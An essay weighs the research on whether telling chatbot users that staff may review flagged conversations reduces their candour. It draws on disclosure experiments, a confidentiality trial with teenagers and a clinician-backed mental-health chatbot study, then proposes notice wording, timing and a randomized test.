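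People still confide in chatbots. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32 percent of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. A student quoted in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) typed long "brain dumps" when overwhelmed, to feel like they were "telling someone (even if it's just ChatGPT)".

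### A virtual interviewer with someone in the next room

An experiment with an animated interviewer comes closest to testing whether people hold back when they think someone is watching. For *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken health interview in 2014. The interviewer asked easy questions first, such as where they came from, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep.

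The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the others that it was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing its lines. Separately, they varied whether a person or software was really in control. This let them distinguish the effect of what participants believed from that of how well the character behaved as an interviewer.

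After exclusions, 154 people remained, 77 in each group. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged, averaging 16.5 on that measure, compared with 18.6 in the other group. They also made less effort to look good. Whether a computer or a person was actually in control made no difference to either result. One participant who had been told about the observers said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

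The effect was probably moderate. Gratch and colleagues report a difference in fear of judgement of 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and standard errors imply only about 0.4. The scores come from questionnaires filled in after the interview and don't measure what people revealed.

Lucas and colleagues reported on people's willingness to disclose information in a related journal article. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* says people spoke more honestly and openly when told they were dealing only with a computer. USC Today reports that they were more honest about their symptoms, however embarrassing, when they believed no human was observing.

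The puppet explanation described a more intrusive arrangement than safety review. In it, a colleague was certainly watching in real time, whereas a chatbot's reviewer probably won't read any particular chat and would do so only after the user had sent it. Timing seems to matter. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which people seal what they write in an envelope so that the interviewer in front of them can't see the answers. People answer more honestly this way, though they know someone will read their answers eventually. Telling users that someone might read their chats later may therefore reduce candour less than the experiment suggests.

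But a reviewer can close an account or call the police, while the colleague in the next room had no power over the participants. The effect could be larger for someone with a reason to fear either outcome.

The researchers seem to have excluded at least 55 of the 239 participants from the analysis because they later gave the wrong answer about who had controlled the character. Some may have realized that they had been misled, especially if they had been told about a human operator and were really talking to clumsy software. Still, the researchers had explained the system in person, with pictures, shortly before the interview, so a line of text at sign-up is likely to leave more people with the wrong idea.

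### What a doctor's promise does

Ford and colleagues tested promises of confidentiality on 562 teenagers at three Californian high schools, in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). Each teenager listened to one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor, who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

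Of the teenagers who heard either promise, 46.5 percent were willing to tell the doctor about sex, drugs or their mental health, compared with 39 percent of those who heard no promise. The promises also made teenagers more willing to come back.

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% (93 of 175) |
| A promise with exceptions | 62% (122 of 196) |
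| A complete promise | 72% (137 of 190) |

The doctor did ten percentage points worse when admitting the exceptions than when making a complete promise. But a chatbot company that reads flagged chats can't truthfully make a complete promise, so the relevant comparison is between a promise with exceptions and saying nothing. The doctor who admitted the exceptions did nine points better than the one who said nothing, but that difference is uncertain. With groups of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 point worse to 19 points better.

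A chatbot company also probably would not see the same gain, because its users start with different expectations of privacy. Teenagers often fear that a doctor will tell others what they say. Of 1,295 Massachusetts students surveyed for *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), 25 percent said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. A doctor's promise of confidentiality reduces that fear. Many chatbot users don't have this fear because they believe they are alone with a machine, and a notice would take away some of that comfort.

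The trial's findings probably apply best to teenagers whose ChatGPT accounts are linked to a parent's. They may already worry about the parent seeing their chats, and explaining what the parent will and won't see could relieve them.

### Privacy controls and a chatbot whose clinicians call

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that warns only some chatbot users about human review and compares what the two groups write. Two studies from 2026 come fairly close.

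Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, recruited 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant imagined using a new chatbot and rated four of nine privacy controls. Being able to delete conversations or an account raised willingness to confide the most, ahead of opting out of training or keeping the processing on the user's own device, which participants found hard to understand.

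An extra identity check at login made participants feel better protected but less willing to use the chatbot, because it got in the way when they were upset. A badly timed notice could have the same effect. But none of the nine controls dealt with human review, and people's guesses about what they would do are weaker evidence than what they type.

Kwesi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which giving people more control led them to take greater risks with what they disclosed. Putting a delete button beside the notice might therefore lead users to disclose more. Users of Gemini or Claude would be worse off for it, because deletion doesn't always remove a chat that a person has reviewed or software has flagged.

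The other study, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), concerns Sona, a mental health chatbot backed by clinicians who phone users. It enrolled one group of American adults in April 2026 and another in July. Before participants answered a questionnaire that asked about suicidal thoughts, the app told them that a member of the clinical team would contact them if their answers raised safety concerns.

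Many disclosed such thoughts anyway. In April, 81 of 624 people, or 13 percent, reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. In July, 20.5 percent of 650 people did, but that group included only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. A plain warning just before the question evidently doesn't deter everyone, but the study had no unwarned group, so it can't show how many people the warning deterred.

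Those who reported suicidal thoughts saw a pop-up that said someone would contact them and gave crisis numbers to use in the meantime. Clinicians began calling after about 11 minutes on average. In April they reached only 25 of the 81. Of the 56 they never reached, 48 talked to Sona again, so the pop-up and the missed calls didn't stop most of them from returning. In July, only 55 of the 99 unreached people had another conversation after the day of their first alert. In both groups, those who came back may have been more guarded.

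Glasner and colleagues invited some of the people contacted in July to an interview, and quote seven of them. These seven were surprised that a person had contacted them, even when they remembered the notice. One had expected an automated message at most. Another had assumed the service was "like 100% ChatGPT". They had seen the notice but hadn't believed it, perhaps because they had learned from other apps not to expect a human.

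Most of those quoted were pleased to get the call. One said it "made me respect the app more", because it showed that someone was paying attention. But anyone who resented the call was probably less likely to give an interview. The participants had also joined a study of a mental health app and received an offer of help, whereas ChatGPT users would be learning about reviewers who can also ban them or report them to the police.

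### The case against a warning, and the case for one

The virtual interviewer experiment gives some support to the worry that a clear warning would silence people who are thinking about suicide. So does the case of the student who told ChatGPT things that were hard to share with a close friend.

If a warning stops a user from disclosing a crisis, the harm depends on how the provider would have responded. The user loses a crisis line referral and whatever comfort the conversation gave if software would only have displayed the number, but much more if a reviewer would have alerted a relative within the hour. OpenAI offers such alerts to adults only through Trusted Contact, where it already shows an in-chat notice. For other adults, the argument against a warning depends on a benefit that OpenAI hasn't said it provides.

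A warning could also lead people to disguise what they write. Ten of the 21 people interviewed in 2024 already took precautions, such as leaving out names and dates. One woman asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old in a book, then talked about herself through the character. That protects her privacy, but a reviewer who saw the chat might dismiss it as fiction.

There is almost no evidence on whether a warning would send attackers elsewhere, because none of these experiments included people planning violence. The Tumbler Ridge shooter kept writing to ChatGPT after a ban, which suggests that some people keep talking even when they know a company has noticed. But cases like hers become known because the person kept writing, whereas someone who stopped after a warning would leave no logs.

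But when a provider stays silent, some users confide in its chatbot because they mistakenly believe no person will read what they write. The young woman who told ChatGPT about her trauma because it wasn't a person might have told it even if she had known about reviewers, but she didn't get to make that decision. The provider can correct the mistake with almost no effort.

A company that doesn't tell users about human review is also unlikely to keep it secret. Users now hear about it from reports of arrests, lawsuits and leaked documents, which usually describe the most alarming cases. Someone who reads a headline about the police may conclude that staff read every conversation. A notice from the company may frighten people less than the news does, because it can explain what leads staff to read a conversation and what doesn't.

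The loss of trust is harder to establish, because nobody has measured how many users confide less, or leave, after learning that a chatbot company's staff can read their chats.

The arguments for warning users seem stronger than those against, at least at sign-up, when few people are in crisis. The arguments against are strongest for a blunt message that appears just as someone begins to describe a suicide plan.

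### How clinicians and crisis lines handle the same problem

Therapists face the same dilemma and have chosen to tell people. The American Psychological Association's ethics code asks psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality at the start where they can. The profession accepts that some patients will hold something back as a result.

Health care providers often don't discuss confidentiality with young patients. *Unveiling Realities* describes a survey by Grilo and colleagues of 1,918 Americans aged 13 to 26, in which only 55 percent of the young women and 44 percent of the young men had ever discussed confidentiality with a provider. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of research on young patients, cites a study in which most adolescents had never discussed it with their mental health provider. The review also found that even brief conversations about confidentiality seem to make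 adolescents more willing to talk about sensitive subjects.

A chatbot company can't simply copy the therapist's explanation, because a therapist can see a patient hesitate and explain further, while a notice is the same for everyone. The patient also already knows that a human is listening, and learns only who else might be told. A chatbot user would learn from the notice both that a person might read the conversation and that it might be passed on. The notice would probably reduce candour more than a therapist's explanation does, but it would also correct a bigger misunderstanding.

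People who phone a crisis line want to reach a human, so they expect someone to be listening. They may be surprised that a supervisor can listen in too, which many lines allow for training and quality, or that the line can send help without their consent. The American 988 Lifeline has its counsellors seek the caller's cooperation first and send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the danger seems imminent.

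Sona's clinicians worked in a similar order. They contacted people by phone, text or email, asked about suicidal thoughts, and offered to write a safety plan. In July's group they completed 71 assessments, finding no sign of suicide risk in 30 and current suicidal thoughts in one. That person described concrete plans, declined a safety plan, and had an emergency contact who couldn't be reached, so the clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. When police visited, the person denied any intent and was not taken to hospital.

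One check in 71 assessments is a small number from one study, but a similar figure could make a notice less frightening. If a chatbot company published the number of chats its staff read, its notice could say that they rarely call the police and state how often they do.

### Which words, and when

On its own, the warning "People may read your chats" leaves users to guess how often and why. Ford's trial suggests starting with what stays private and then giving the exceptions. A notice could read, "Our staff don't normally read your chats. If our software detects that someone may be in danger, a trained reviewer may read the conversation."

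A company can use the first sentence only if it is accurate. It would be more accurate for Anthropic than for OpenAI, which would also have to mention the contractors who grade ordinary chats.

Nine of the 21 interviewees in 2024 wanted the chatbot to notice when a conversation turned to mental health and offer a privacy prompt or a chat that wouldn't be saved. One suggested a pop-up reading, "This is private. Do you want to proceed?" If software could flag the chat for a human reviewer, that message would falsely reassure users just as they began to discuss their mental health.

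The best time for a notice depends on what the user can still do about it.

| When | What the user can still do | What the evidence suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Decide what to use the chatbot for | People skip long documents, but a Sona user asked for a separate page here | Easily forgotten |
| Beside the text box | Reword a message or not send it | Many Sona users disclosed after a warning just before the question | May put off someone in crisis |
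| At the flag | Stop, add an explanation or seek help | Most unreached Sona users came back after a pop-up in April, fewer in July | Could tip off an attacker |
| Afterwards | Complain, or write differently next time | Sona users were surprised by a call but often glad of it | Too late for what they have already written |

The Sona user who wanted a notice at sign-up asked for "an actual page", not "one of the thousand pages" of terms. Such a page would reach far more people than a policy, but only once. Gratch and colleagues cite research in which people using a text-based system grew less concerned about making a good impression over time. If chatbot users do the same, they will be most open long after they have forgotten the sign-up page.

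A short line beside the text box could remind users that people may review flagged conversations. It would be less abrupt than a pop-up in the middle of a crisis, though people tend to stop noticing anything always on the screen. A company could vary when the line appears, for instance by showing it again after a few months or when a user opts out of having their chats used for training.

### An experiment that would help settle it

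A provider could test this by randomly dividing new users into four groups. The first would get only the existing policy. The second would see "People may read your chats" at sign-up. The third would see the longer wording with the exceptions at sign-up, and the fourth would see it beside the text box. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of wording, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of timing.

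A university would have trouble running the study because, if its consent form tells participants that researchers will read their chats, it also warns the group that gets no notice. A provider could avoid this by having software count disclosures and giving researchers only the totals. An ethics board would have to approve the test, and reviewers would handle dangerous chats as usual.

Averages over all users could hide a warning's effect on what people say. In interviews for *Considerations of Privacy and Confidentiality in Developing a Clinical Support Tool*, teenagers who had never smoked said privacy wouldn't change their answers about tobacco, because they had nothing to hide. One thought that friends who smoked would answer differently. The provider should therefore ask participants beforehand, in a confidential survey, about matters such as suicidal thoughts and drinking. It could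 then measure how many of those with something to disclose told the chatbot about it.

The experiment would therefore have to be large. Suppose 30 percent of users with suicidal thoughts would mention them without a notice and 25 percent would with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the provider would need about 1,250 such users in each group. If 13 percent of users have suicidal thoughts, as in Sona's April group, that means about 9,600 users per group, or more than 38,000 altogether. OpenAI could easily find that many. But at a rate of one in 100,000, the experiment would probably include nobody preparing an attack, so it couldn't settle the argument about violence.

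The provider could measure understanding by asking everyone a week later whether an employee might read their chats, what would lead to that, and whether turning off training would prevent it. After a month, it could tell the policy-only group about the reviewers and compare their trust in the company with that of people who had known from the start. The difference would measure how much trust the company loses when users find out late.

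At follow-up, researchers should also ask participants whether they had talked to a friend, a doctor or a helpline. If people who saw a notice wrote less about suicide to the chatbot but spoke more often to someone who could help, the drop in disclosure would not be a reason to remove the notice.
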